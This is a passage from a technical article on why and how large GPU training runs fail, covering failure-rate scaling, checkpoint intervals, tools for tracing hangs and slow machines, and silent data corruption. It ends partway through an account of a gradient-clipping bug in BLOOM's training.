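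A single query of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026, limited to papers since June 2025, returned no benchmark in which an agent diagnoses a live, failing training run on several nodes, but one query isn't enough to rule out that one exists. The closest results fall into two groups, each covering part of the problem.

The first group tests agents on failures in distributed software in general. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to trace 120 real bugs in 11 widely used systems to the code that caused them, and *DDBench* (2026) gives agents evidence such as cluster logs. The second group consists of diagnostic tools for training clusters. *CCL-D* (2026) diagnoses slow and hung jobs, with experiments on up to 4,000 GPUs. *ARGUS* (2026), built for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, detects anomalies automatically but still relies on engineers to confirm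 the root cause. Its developers are trying language-model agents for that last step and report that diagnosis takes minutes instead of tens of minutes, but they call this experience preliminary.

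## Why failures that are routine on a cluster are rare on one GPU

A single GPU can work for years without a fault, but a large training run uses thousands of GPUs and stops when any one of them fails, which happens several times a day. A small test of an agent is therefore very unlikely to produce a failing run by chance.

### The scaling rule

Suppose a GPU fails on average once every M hours, at a constant rate. The chance that it works for t hours without a failure is e^(−t/M). If N GPUs fail independently, the chance that all of them last t hours is the product of N such terms:

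P(no failure) = (e^(−t/M))^N = e^(−Nt/M)

This is the formula for one GPU with M/N in place of M, so the job fails about every M/N hours.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. M is therefore about 50,700 GPU-hours, or almost six years of running one GPU. This estimate includes every cause of interruption, so it applies to a GPU together with its share of the server, the network and the software.

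| GPUs | Average time between failures | Chance of at least one failure in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 years | 0.016% |
| 8 | 264 days | 0.13% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 92% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | over 99.99% |

At this rate, a tester would expect one failure in about 6,300 eight-hour tests on a single GPU. Foreman uses a similar rule of thumb, one failure per node per year.

### What failed in the Llama 3 run

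| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, including its memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software and outside services | 56 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other server parts | 21 | 5% |
| Communication timeouts, cause unknown | 7 | 2% |

The shares here come from Meta's counts. Meta's text gives the GPU share as 58.7% because it lists 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 of 419 is 35.3%. The counts add up to 419, so the 30.1% is probably wrong.

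Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days. Automatic systems handled the other problems, and the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

### Newer counts

Failure rates vary between clusters, but not enough to make failures likely in a small test. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 11 months of jobs on two Meta clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts the incidents in two runs on 9,600 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for Meta's larger runs. The last two columns below follow from these papers' figures, assuming eight GPUs per server.

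| Run or cluster | GPUs | Time between failures | GPU-hours per failure | Chance of failure in 8 hours on 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 50,700 | 0.13% |
| RSC-1, from its average rate | 4,096 | 7.2 hours | 29,500 | 0.22% |
| RSC-2, from its average rate | 1,024 | 80 hours | 82,100 | 0.08% |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | about 14 hours | 134,000 | 0.05% |
| ByteDance, mixture of experts | 9,600 | about 8 hours | 74,000 | 0.09% |
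| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,500 | 0.08% |
| Meta, largest scale | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 | 0.21% |

The rows differ in what they count. The research-cluster rates include only node failures and those that a hardware or system check could explain, while the ByteDance rows include faulty code. The table leaves out manual restarts to change code or data, of which Wan and colleagues recorded 20 in the dense run and 31 in the other. Counting planned stops can distort comparisons. For example, Wan and colleagues say that hardware failures interrupted Llama 3 every 2.78 hours, but that figure counts all 466 interruptions, including 47 planned ones.

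The last row is hard to explain. At the 32,000-GPU job's failure rate per server, a 100,000-GPU job would fail every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues give 18 minutes, which they call an estimate in one place and production data in another. They do not say why the rate per server is almost three times as high.

The causes of interruptions also change. Of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list for the 32,000-GPU job, faulty GPU computation caused only 7%, after Meta had begun to isolate malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. GPU memory was now the largest cause, at 23%, followed by devices on the PCIe connections inside servers, at 18%. PCIe faults had been negligible before, and some of the new ones came from a firmware bug in storage drives.

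ByteDance recorded 55,365 incidents in three months across all its training jobs, most of them presumably much smaller. About 72% came with a clear sign, such as an error message, and 17% were manual restarts. The other 11% were hangs, drops in speed and invalid numerical values, whose causes are harder to find. There were 5,506 hangs among 778,135 jobs, so an engineer who starts one job at a time would seldom see one, but a company that runs thousands of jobs a day would see dozens a day.

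### Whether failures are independent

Kokolis and colleagues tested the scaling rule on real jobs and found that on RSC-1, the time between failures fell roughly in proportion to 1/N from 32 to 4,096 GPUs. Their figure of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs does not fit this pattern, because the cluster's average failure rate implies 29 hours and they report about 10 hours for jobs roughly four times as large.

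Failures are not spread evenly over machines. Kokolis and colleagues found 24 "lemon" nodes on RSC-1, 1.2% of the total, that kept causing failures although they passed the usual health checks. Removing the lemon nodes from both clusters cut the failure rate of jobs on at least 512 GPUs from 14% to 4%. At the same company, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. A few bad machines can therefore raise the average failure rate a great deal, so a typical GPU fails less often than the average suggests.

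Several machines can also fail together. Wan and colleagues consider this extremely rare, and they assume that machines fail independently when deciding how many spares to keep ready. They estimate each machine's daily chance of failure, calculate how many of the job's machines might fail at once, and keep enough spares to cover 99% of cases. For a job on 1,024 machines, four spares are enough. But a failed network switch can cut off 32 machines, so they tested that case separately.

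Software faults can affect even more machines at once. On RSC-1, a driver bug was the main cause of job failures in late 2023. The cluster's 30-day average failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 node-days during the period studied. A job on 16,384 GPUs would fail on average every 4.7 hours at the lowest rate and every 40 minutes at the highest. Some apparent increases came from new health checks, which detected problems that had probably existed before.

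Correlation changes the timing of failures more than their long-run number. If each failure stops the job once, the failure rates of the machines add up, even when the failures are not independent. But when failures come in bursts, the quiet periods between them are longer. If Meta's 419 interruptions had come in pairs, the chance of at least one interruption in an eight-hour period would have been 73% instead of 92%. For a test on one GPU, the chance would be tiny either way, and a failure in the network between nodes could not stop the job because the test doesn't use that network.

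### How often to save a checkpoint

The failure rate determines how often a run should save its state. As in the AuroraGPT example, the best interval between saves is T = √(2CF), where C is the time training stops for each save and F = M/N is the time between failures of the whole job. If a restart takes time R, a run that saves at this interval loses about this share of its time:

L = √(2C/F) + R/F

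The first term covers the saves and the work the job has to repeat after failures, and the second covers the restarts.

In the Llama 3 case, F is 186 minutes. If each save stopped training for one minute, the best interval between saves would be 19 minutes, and saving and repeated work would together take up about 10% of the time. A five-minute restart after each failure would add almost 3%. Since Meta reports more than 90% useful time, its saves probably stopped training for much less than a minute.

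At the same failure rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would need to save a checkpoint about every 8 minutes and would lose 26% of its time, not counting restarts. For one GPU, the formula gives a checkpoint every 41 hours. So an agent in an eight-hour test on one GPU has little reason to save checkpoints against hardware failures, and it would hardly ever score worse for saving none.

ByteDance instead reduced C, the time each save stops training. Its system copies the training state to the server's main memory while computation continues, and sends a backup to another server. On 16,384 GPUs, a save stopped training for about 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for a standard save. With a stop that short and a failure every three hours, the best interval between saves is about 20 seconds, and the system can save after every training step.

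The company also shortened restarts. It replaces failed machines from the pool of spares, which have already loaded the software and passed their checks. When engineers change only the code, the job keeps its machines and software environment, which reduced scheduling time on 16,384 GPUs from 768 to 65 seconds. Wan and colleagues report that the dense run spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

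### Recovery at 100,000 GPUs

Restarting the whole job after every failure worked well at 32,000 GPUs, where Meta spent 95% to 97% of the time on useful training. At about 100,000 GPUs, a restart took up to 10 minutes, even after extensive optimization. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds on 98,000. The first training step after a restart could also take several minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a normal step.

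With a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart, only 8 minutes are left for training, or 44% of the time. The true share would be lower because this does not include work lost since the last checkpoint. The estimate also depends heavily on the unexplained failure rate. With a failure every 50 minutes, it would be 80%.

Salpekar and colleagues built a system that restarts only part of the job. They divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 replicas, each with a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its replica stops for repair and the other 11 continue with a smaller batch. The repaired replica then has to catch up without making the others wait:

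1. At the start of a step, say step 100, the replicas compare their positions. The repaired replica is behind.
2. While the others train on step 100, the repaired replica copies their weights and optimizer state from the end of step 99.
3. At the end of step 100, the healthy replicas contribute their gradients and the repaired one contributes zeros. All 12 receive the same sum and make the same update, so they begin step 101 with identical weights.

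The team tried this once at full scale by shutting down a replica on purpose. Training stopped for about three minutes after the failure and for another 100 seconds when the replica rejoined. The team's estimate of useful time assumes only three minutes of stopping in total, followed by seven minutes with 11 of the 12 replicas:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

The same calculation gives about 72% with the stops the team measured. Two avoidable 45-second delays made up half of the three-minute stop. The team has found fixes for both but has not tested them at full scale.

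Losing a replica also changes the amount of text in a training step, which could affect learning. In smaller experiments on 256 GPUs, removing up to three replicas for 4,000 steps made the loss fluctuate, but the results eventually matched those of an uninterrupted run.

### Faults that a small test can include

The scaling rule explains why hardware rarely breaks during a small test, but many software faults do not depend on chance. If two ranks call collectives in different orders, they can hang every time, even with only two processes. A kernel that mishandles texts of different lengths can crash on one GPU.

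Such faults are common even in large jobs. Wan and colleagues traced the causes of 92 failures in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, which were hangs, illegal memory accesses or invalid numerical values. User code caused 47 of them, including 41 of the 62 illegal memory accesses, and infrastructure caused the other 45.

Some software faults do appear only on large clusters. Foreman's background checkpoints crashed the job only when it ran on 512 or more nodes. At Meta, replicas in an emulation of 100,000 GPUs took nine seconds to agree on which of them were healthy, until engineers reduced the time to 0.7 seconds. A small test of the same code could have missed the delay.

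Testers can also inject faults instead of waiting for them. Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 failures into jobs that each used hundreds of GPUs. At Llama 3's failure rate, a job on 500 GPUs would take 17 years to produce that many by itself. But the testers decide which faults to inject and how often, and Meta's counts show that the mix of real faults can change from one run to the next.

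## How hangs, crashes and slow machines are traced

When a job on thousands of GPUs stops, engineers first have to find the rank or machine that caused it. The error message often points to the wrong one, because in synchronous training a fault on one rank makes all the others wait, and any of them may be the first to report an error.

### Why the error comes from the wrong rank

Ranks must join collectives in the same order and, in most cases, pass data of matching sizes and types. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, does not check any of this, so after a mismatch the ranks can wait forever.

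PyTorch runs a watchdog, a separate thread on each rank's CPU that checks whether collectives have finished. If one takes longer than a set limit, ten minutes by default, the watchdog stops the job with an error. On 16,384 GPUs, a ten-minute wait wastes about 2,700 GPU-hours.

PyTorch's *Flight Recorder*, a March 2026 article about the diagnostic tool of the same name, explains why this error is hard to use. The rank that reports the error was waiting for another rank, so it is rarely the cause. The message names the collective where it was waiting, which may come well after the original mistake. The message also includes a call stack, the list of functions a program is in the middle of running, but this is the watchdog's stack, not the training program's.

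In each of four training frameworks at Meta, more than 60% of the errors engineers call "NCCL watchdog timeouts" began on the CPU, though the name suggests a network problem. A CPU may be stuck loading data or saving a checkpoint, or it may have taken a different path through the code. For example, a rank that runs out of data one step early leaves the training loop while the others wait for its gradients. Network and hardware faults caused 20% to 30% of the timeouts, and the rest came from GPU kernels that hung or collectives with the wrong arguments.

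At ByteDance, by contrast, Wan and colleagues attribute 21 of 26 hangs in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs to infrastructure and the other five to user code. These figures are hard to compare with Meta's because ByteDance's infrastructure category includes some software, such as remote storage, and three of Meta's four frameworks train recommendation systems rather than language models.

### One timeout, step by step

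Liu, Wu and Thakore (2026), in *Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts*, describe a typical case, simplified from incidents at Meta. A job stops during the backward pass, and the error names an all-reduce with sequence number 812. An engineer, or an agent, can trace it as follows:

1. Find the last collective that each rank issued. Most ranks are at 812, a few are still at 811, and one has stopped issuing collectives altogether.
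2. Go back through the records to the last point where all ranks agree. Here they agree up to the end of one training step. In the next step, the one silent rank never reaches the gradient exchange, so the trouble began there and not at collective 812.
3. Look at the silent rank's call stack. If the rank is inside the data loader, a checkpoint save or the compiler, it has probably stalled. If it is in code that the other ranks have not reached, such as an error handler, it has taken a different path. In this case it had returned early from the training step.
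4. Read the code to find the condition that sent it there. It might be a rule for stopping early that only one rank evaluates, or an error that one rank caught and handled by itself.
5. Make all ranks take the decision together, for instance by having one rank decide and broadcast the result. Also add a check that the ranks agree, so that if the fault returns, the job fails at once with a clear message.

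If the ranks at 811 share a pipeline with the silent rank, they may have fallen behind the rest only because they are waiting for its data.

The third step requires the call stack because a stalled rank and a rank on a different code path can leave the same record, a missing collective, but need different repairs. An engineer who mistakes a wrong path for a stall might raise the time limit, which would only make the job wait longer before failing.

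### Tools that compare the ranks

Flight Recorder collects the evidence for the first two steps. Each rank keeps a list of its recent collectives in CPU memory, with new entries overwriting the oldest. Each entry records the collective's type, size, data type and call stack, whether the CPU has scheduled it, and whether the GPU has started or completed it.

When one watchdog detects a timeout, it alerts all ranks over a separate network channel, and each rank saves its list. The separate channel matters because the stuck rank's records are usually the most useful. At Meta, close to 100% of these saves include every rank. A program called fr_trace then lines up the records and lists the mismatches. PyTorch gives no figure for how often this identifies the right cause.

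A mismatch can also be misleading. In one case at Meta, some GPUs were stuck in an all-to-all with equal shares of data and others in an all-to-all with unequal shares. Engineers first tried to work out why the GPUs had chosen different versions of the same operation, but the call stacks showed that these were two consecutive operations. Wrong input sizes had caused some GPUs to finish the first one too early and move on to the second.

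*SCOUT* (2026) describes a tool that keeps its evidence outside the training process, so the evidence survives if the process freezes. Each rank regularly publishes its position in the training step. Just before a collective, it also publishes a short description of the call it is about to make. A rank that has fallen behind shows an earlier position. If a few ranks publish a different description from the rest, the tool attributes the hang to software on those ranks.

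Meta traces hangs in its largest jobs with a tool that builds a wait-for graph, which shows what each part of the job is waiting for. For example, a gradient all-reduce might be unable to finish because one GPU is still waiting for data from the next pipeline stage, which is stuck in a tensor-parallel all-reduce. Because the tensor-parallel all-reduce is not waiting for any other collective, the tool then builds a second graph, of the GPUs in that all-reduce, to find the one that never joined or that joined but made no progress.

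The tool collects data from all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds and completes an analysis in under five seconds, even with 32,000 or more GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues injected hangs into test jobs, and the tool traced 97.8% of them to the right server. For the rest, it gave a short list of candidates that included the right server. The test jobs were much smaller, so the tool's accuracy at 32,000 GPUs is less certain than its speed. A wait-for graph is less useful when two ranks call collectives in opposite orders, because each waits for the other and the graph shows a loop without showing which rank is wrong.

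### CCL-D and the six-minute diagnosis

*CCL-D*, a system from Ant Group, also looks inside each collective. Its probes count how many pieces of data each GPU has sent and received, and how fast the counts rise. After a hang, a short set of rules finds the culprit:

- If a rank never entered the collective, that rank is the cause.
- If all ranks entered but only some are stuck, the ranks that are not stuck are the cause, because they must have run a different operation.
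- If all ranks are stuck, the likely cause is hardware, and the tool names the rank that has sent or received the least.

In a test on 16 GPUs, CCL-D diagnosed all three kinds of hang and all three kinds of slowdown. The best of five alternatives, which compares call stacks, handled only the hangs, but the CCL-D team had built the version used in the test. CCL-D's probes slowed training by less than 1%.

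In one month of production use, CCL-D diagnosed 18 hangs in about six minutes each. The system waits five minutes before treating a collective as hung, then takes up to one minute to find the faulty rank. In a month without the system, engineers needed 47 hours per hang on average, but that average is based on only four cases.

Although the cluster has 4,000 GPUs, 16 of the 36 hangs and slowdowns in the two months occurred in jobs on 128 GPUs or fewer, and only three in jobs on more than 2,048. The team gives no error rate for the production cases, so the six-minute figure is good evidence of speed but weaker evidence of accuracy at full scale.

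### Evicting machines before finding the cause

Crashes are usually easier to trace than hangs because they leave an error message or exit code. ByteDance's ByteRobust also checks the machines directly every few seconds. It detects a lost GPU in 10 seconds and a failed network card in 30, whereas the watchdog would take about ten minutes. If the evidence clearly points to one machine, ByteRobust replaces it and restarts the job.

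When the evidence is less clear, the system stops the job and tests the GPUs, then the links within each machine and between neighboring machines. If every test passes, it retries the job. If the job fails again, it goes back to an earlier version of the training code. In 19 large jobs, replacing machines after a live check resolved 33% of failures, retrying resolved 23% and going back to older code resolved 9%, all without anyone needing to understand the fault first.

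A hung job writes no new log entries, so ByteRobust compares call stacks. In one example with 16 machines, machines 0 to 11 had finished the backward pass and were waiting to exchange gradients. Machine 15 was stuck in an all-gather, machine 14 was trying to send data, and machines 12 and 13 were trying to receive it. ByteRobust treats the largest groups of identical stacks as healthy and looks for a parallel group that contains all the remaining machines. Machines 12 to 15 formed one pipeline, so ByteRobust evicted all four.

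Wan and colleagues chose this approach because leaving a cluster idle wastes far more GPU time than evicting a few healthy machines. Diagnosing that hang by hand had taken them more than an hour and a half. On a job with 9,600 GPUs, a 90-minute wait would waste 14,400 GPU-hours. The system typically evicts eight machines from a job of that size, and six or seven of them are healthy. Seven healthy machines with eight GPUs each would have to sit idle for almost 11 days to waste as much.

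In another case, a job hung while evaluating the model. The call stacks pointed to a pipeline on six machines, so the system evicted all six and restarted training on spares. Engineers then ran stress tests in the background for several days and found that two of the six had defective GPU cores.

In ByteDance's two production runs, evicting a group of machines resolved 24 hangs and slowdowns, and returning to older code resolved 25, so hardware was far from the only problem. A successful restart does not prove the evicted machines were faulty, because restarting alone can clear a temporary fault.

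### Slow machines

A straggler is harder to notice than a hang because the job keeps running and reports no error. If each GPU is slow with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N GPUs is slow is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.01%, the chance is 0.08% for eight GPUs, 10% for 1,024 and 81% for 16,384.

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, estimated how much stragglers slowed 3,079 ByteDance jobs from early 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. They replaced the measured time of each operation with a typical time for its kind and simulated how long the job would have taken. Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours.

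Larger jobs were not clearly slower, although the formula suggests they would be. One reason is that the formula describes faulty GPUs, which caused most of the delay in only 1.7% of the affected jobs. Those jobs took about three times as long as they should have, compared with an average of 1.28 times. Lin and colleagues also note that engineers watch and tune the largest jobs more closely.

More often, the cause was how engineers had divided the work. In 39.3% of jobs, most of the delay came from the last pipeline stage, which also computes the loss. In one test, computing the output probabilities took more than nine times as long as an ordinary layer. Moving layers to other stages by hand made that job 9.9% faster, but the last stage was still the slowest.

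Uneven text lengths affected 21.4% of jobs. One text of 32,000 tokens needs about 32 times as much attention computation as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens. Pauses for garbage collection, when a program frees unused memory, also caused delays. Replacing a machine would not fix these problems.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training on a 504-GPU cluster. It cites a study by Wu et al. (not the team behind RSIBench-Infra) in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had stragglers and took 35% longer on average. On the 504-GPU cluster, nobody recorded the speed of each step, so operators found slow nodes only by comparing one session with another.

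To find a slow GPU, a tool can look for the one that spends the least time in collectives. Suppose three GPUs reach an all-reduce after 1.0 second and a fourth after 1.2 seconds, and the transfer itself takes 0.1 seconds. The first three spend 0.3 seconds in the all-reduce, mostly waiting, while the slow one spends only 0.1. Meta's tool uses this rule. CCL-D first checks whether computation or communication is slow by calculating

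P = (T_max − T_min) ÷ (T_max − T_base)

where T_max and T_min are the longest and shortest times any rank spends in the collective and T_base is the normal time. In the example, P = (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ (0.3 − 0.1) = 1, which means that one GPU's computation is slow. If the network were slow instead, all four GPUs would spend about 0.3 seconds in the all-reduce and P would be close to 0. CCL-D would then name the rank with the lowest sending or receiving rate.

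Some slow nodes pass the usual tests. *Guard* (2026) describes a system that monitors nodes during training and tests suspicious ones separately under realistic load. Its developers report that the system made training steps up to 70% more efficient and cut the variation between runs from 20% to 1%.

To help explain why a machine is slow, *ARGUS* records every kernel on every GPU, along with CPU call stacks and the length of each training phase. This slows training by less than 2%. It condenses the kernel records into summaries about 3,700 times smaller so that it can compare thousands of ranks as they run. In one job on 4,096 GPUs, slow periods wasted 23,758 GPU-hours, or 7% of the job's computing time.

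### What still needs an engineer

| Tool | What it finds | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Flight Recorder with fr_trace | ranks and collectives that disagree | why they disagree |
| Meta's wait-for graph | the server that blocks the job | why it stopped |
| ByteRobust | a group of machines to evict | which machine is faulty, if any |
| CCL-D | a rank and the probable type of fault | the exact device or line of code |
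| ARGUS | a few slow ranks and their slow kernels | confirming the cause |

In one of Meta's hangs, some ranks skipped a collective that combined performance metrics. The records showed which ranks had skipped it, but engineers had to read the code to find the cause, a faulty condition that depended on each rank's data. Liu and colleagues say that debugging a watchdog timeout typically takes hours to days, and they now have an agent do much of the code reading.

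Sometimes the cause lies outside both the training code and the faulty part. One job at ByteDance slowed down because a diagnostic program had removed a limit on the GPUs' clock speed, which unexpectedly made them run slower. To find the cause, an engineer would have to consider what had recently happened to the machines as well as compare the ranks.

A test that gives an agent complete records and only requires it to identify the rank at fault would measure what ordinary programs already do in seconds or minutes. A more useful test would require the agent to explain why the ranks came to differ and make a repair that keeps the fault from returning.

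## Silent data corruption and silent software errors

A training job with a defective chip or a subtle bug can run at full speed while the model learns from wrong numbers. Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when faulty hardware returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Software bugs can produce the same symptoms, so engineers must first determine whether the fault is in a machine or in the code.

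### Why a chip is wrong only sometimes

A calculation uses only some of a chip's circuits, so a weak circuit causes errors only when a calculation uses it, and often only for certain input values or under heavy load.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, traced the errors of one GPU at ByteDance to a matrix multiplication and repeated it 920,000 times. One output should have been −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The estimated error rate was two in a billion. This must be the rate per output number, because even one bad multiplication in 920,000 would be a much higher rate. When the team rescaled the inputs, the errors appeared only in certain ranges of values.

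How often a defective node makes errors also depends on its load. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared defective nodes with healthy ones. One defective node produced wrong gradients at every training step, but rarely made errors when more frequent comparisons slowed it down.

Chips can also become defective with age. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment caught only 25% of the faults, and 40% appeared about a year after deployment. According to the vendor's analysis, intensive computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

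Memory error correction does not catch wrong results from a GPU's arithmetic units. When a GPU writes a number to memory, the hardware also stores a few check bits derived from the number. If a stored bit later flips, the number and its check bits no longer match. But if an arithmetic unit computes 6 × 7 = 40, the hardware derives the check bits from 40, so they match the wrong result.

### How often it happens

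In 2023, Google estimated that SDC affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions to it. The newest figures come from Lei and colleagues, whose detection system found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days.

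Meta's figures work out to one incident per 3.5 million GPU-hours, but they include only cases that interrupted the run. Most of the incidents at ByteDance set off no alarm in the training software, so Meta may have had others that nobody noticed.

### One wrong number, step by step

Suppose 128 GPUs each hold a full copy of a model. In the backward pass, each GPU computes the gradient of a weight matrix as a matrix product. For one weight, the correct gradient is 0.001 on every GPU, but a defective GPU returns 128.

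The all-reduce averages the 128 values to about 1 instead of 0.001. Every GPU then makes the same wrong update, so comparing the copies of the model afterwards doesn't reveal the error.

The error also enters the optimizer's memory. With the settings that Ma and colleagues used, Adam updates its two running averages, m and v, and then the weight w, like this:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.99v + 0.01g²

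w ← w − η × m/√v

An erroneous gradient of g = 1 raises m to about 0.1 and √v to about 0.1, so the weight moves by η, the learning rate. Over the following steps m shrinks faster than √v, and the error moves the weight by about 10η in total. After that, √v is still far too large for a normal gradient of 0.001, so the weight learns too slowly for about 900 steps.

Every checkpoint from those steps contains the wrong weight and the wrong averages. A team that notices a problem therefore can't simply return to the newest checkpoint, and going back too far discards good work. *SCOUT* repeats parts of the computation on several replicas during training and marks a checkpoint as safe only if the repeated results have all matched.

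### NaN, crash, spike or drift

The effect of the error depends on its size and location. If a calculation subtracts infinity from infinity, the result is NaN, short for "not a number". Any arithmetic with a NaN gives another NaN, so a single one can spread to the whole model within a step or two. NaNs are easy to notice, but their cause is hard to identify because bad data and coding errors can also produce them.

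Corruption can also crash the job at a line of code that is correct. In one of Zheng and colleagues' cases, a GPU miscounted the tokens going to each expert in a mixture-of-experts model, and the program stopped at a later line with an error about mismatched sizes.

A larger error in the weights may cause a loss spike. ByteDance engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster, and six had loss spikes, several of them at different steps. A coding error would usually recur at the same point, so they suspected the hardware and later confirmed that a GPU was defective. Spikes can also come from the data or the optimizer.

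The least visible outcome is slow drift, which Ma and colleagues measured. They took 15 nodes that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both nodes in a pair trained the same model on the same data, with a compiler that ensured healthy nodes produced identical results, so any difference came from the defective node.

To measure the damage from each step separately, the team copied the healthy node's weights to the defective one after every step. The error in the gradient was never more than 5.1% of the gradient's size. In another experiment, the team let the errors accumulate over 2,500 steps in a model with about 8 billion parameters. The loss curves looked identical, but the weights moved steadily apart.

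Drift does not necessarily make a model worse. The weights drifted at similar rates on most nodes, even though some nodes made errors far more often than others. A small disturbance seems to be enough to change the path of training, much as a different data order would. When the team fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks, in most cases the defective nodes changed no more answers than a new random data order did.

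The one severe exception was on a reading-comprehension task, where one node had a loss spike near the end of fine-tuning and the finished model got every question wrong. The model from the healthy node got 91% right. Two other nodes had spikes earlier in the same task and recovered.

These experiments probably exaggerate the effect of one bad node in a large run, because the defective node did all the computing and no healthy replicas diluted its errors. But 2,500 steps may be too few for rare, serious errors to appear.

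Other researchers inject artificial errors, which gives them more control, though real defects may follow different patterns. The errors injected in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) produced NaNs, short spikes and lasting drift in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Repeating the latest step whenever an update looked harmful largely prevented the damage. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that errors in the forward pass did the most lasting harm in the part of attention that determines how strongly each token draws on the others. Protecting the vulnerable parts slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

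### Finding the defective chip

| Method | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tests | hours per GPU, outside training | faults that need the job's own data |
| Checksums with later verification | 0.86% of speed at ByteDance | operations without a check, errors hidden by rounding |
| Replay on separate groups of machines | machines leave normal training | faults that do not recur during the replay |
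| One extra replica for checking | under 1% more GPUs with 128 replicas | replicas it is not checking at that step |

Stress tests run standard calculations with known answers, but a GPU that passes may still be defective. Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, whereas Lei and colleagues say diagnostic suites find about 70%. Both teams worked at ByteDance, so the difference probably comes from using different tests or counting different GPUs.

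Checksums test matrix products during training. If C = AB, and w is a column of ones, then

Cw = A(Bw)

If C = AB, summing each row of C must give the same result as multiplying A by the row sums of B. For n × n matrices, the product takes about 2n³ operations and the check about 6n². With n = 4,096, the check adds 0.07% to the arithmetic.

Rounding makes this check difficult because the two sides never agree exactly. The usual limit on their difference assumes that n times the relative rounding error is at most 0.01. That product is about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers but 32 for BF16, a format common in training. With BF16, Ma and colleagues got false alarms on healthy nodes. With 32-bit numbers, the check often raised an alarm on only one of the defective nodes, perhaps because the other errors were too small or arose outside matrix products.

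Lei and colleagues' system, AEGIS, avoids this problem by using the higher precision that GPUs use internally to add up products. If a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats the calculation while the GPU is idle, for example between microbatches. When a job recomputes activations to save memory, AEGIS also compares the two results. After the company deployed AEGIS, other methods found only one further case, but that count excludes any cases that every method missed.

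A replay repeats a suspicious part of the run and compares the results bit for bit. This only works if the job is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give exactly the same outputs. Ordinary training often isn't, because the order of additions can vary between runs and affects rounding. In BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Engineers therefore have to keep the order of communication, the random numbers and the choice of kernels the same in every run. At ByteDance, this changed the step time by no more than 0.01%.

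Wan and colleagues use two rounds of replay to find a bad machine. With 24 machines, numbered from 0, they first form six groups of four consecutive machines and run a smaller version of the job on each group. If machine 13 is defective, the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. They then regroup the machines by the remainder when each machine's number is divided by six and run the job again. This time the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. The method assumes that only one machine is at fault and that it fails in both rounds.

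Zheng and colleagues' newer system, SDCHunter, gives two halves of the cluster the same data and compares short fingerprints at the boundaries between pipeline stages. Computing the fingerprints slows the job by 3%, not counting the duplicated work. Once the system has isolated the faulty stage, training resumes on healthy machines within an hour. SDCHunter then compares every intermediate result offline to find the faulty GPU. It has handled 40 incidents.

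Rare faults still take a lot of computing to find. If a fault appears in a share p of replays, engineers need 1/p replays on average to see it once. Among the defective GPUs in the study, p ranged from 100% down to one in 100 million. Zheng and colleagues estimate that using ordinary replay to find a fault that appears once in 10,000 steps would take almost three times as much computing as the whole training run.

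### When every machine makes the same mistake

Replays on other hardware can't expose a software bug, because every healthy machine reproduces the same error. In 2022, such a bug affected BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face trained on 384 GPUs.

Tensor parallelism splits large weight matrices across GPUs, but each GPU keeps a full copy of small layers such as LayerNorm, which rescales activations. These copies must stay identical. BLOOM's optimizer used gradient clipping, which shrinks a gradient that exceeds a limit. Because of a bug, it clipped the small layers' gradients on only the first GPU of each group, so the GPUs made different updates and their copies diverged.

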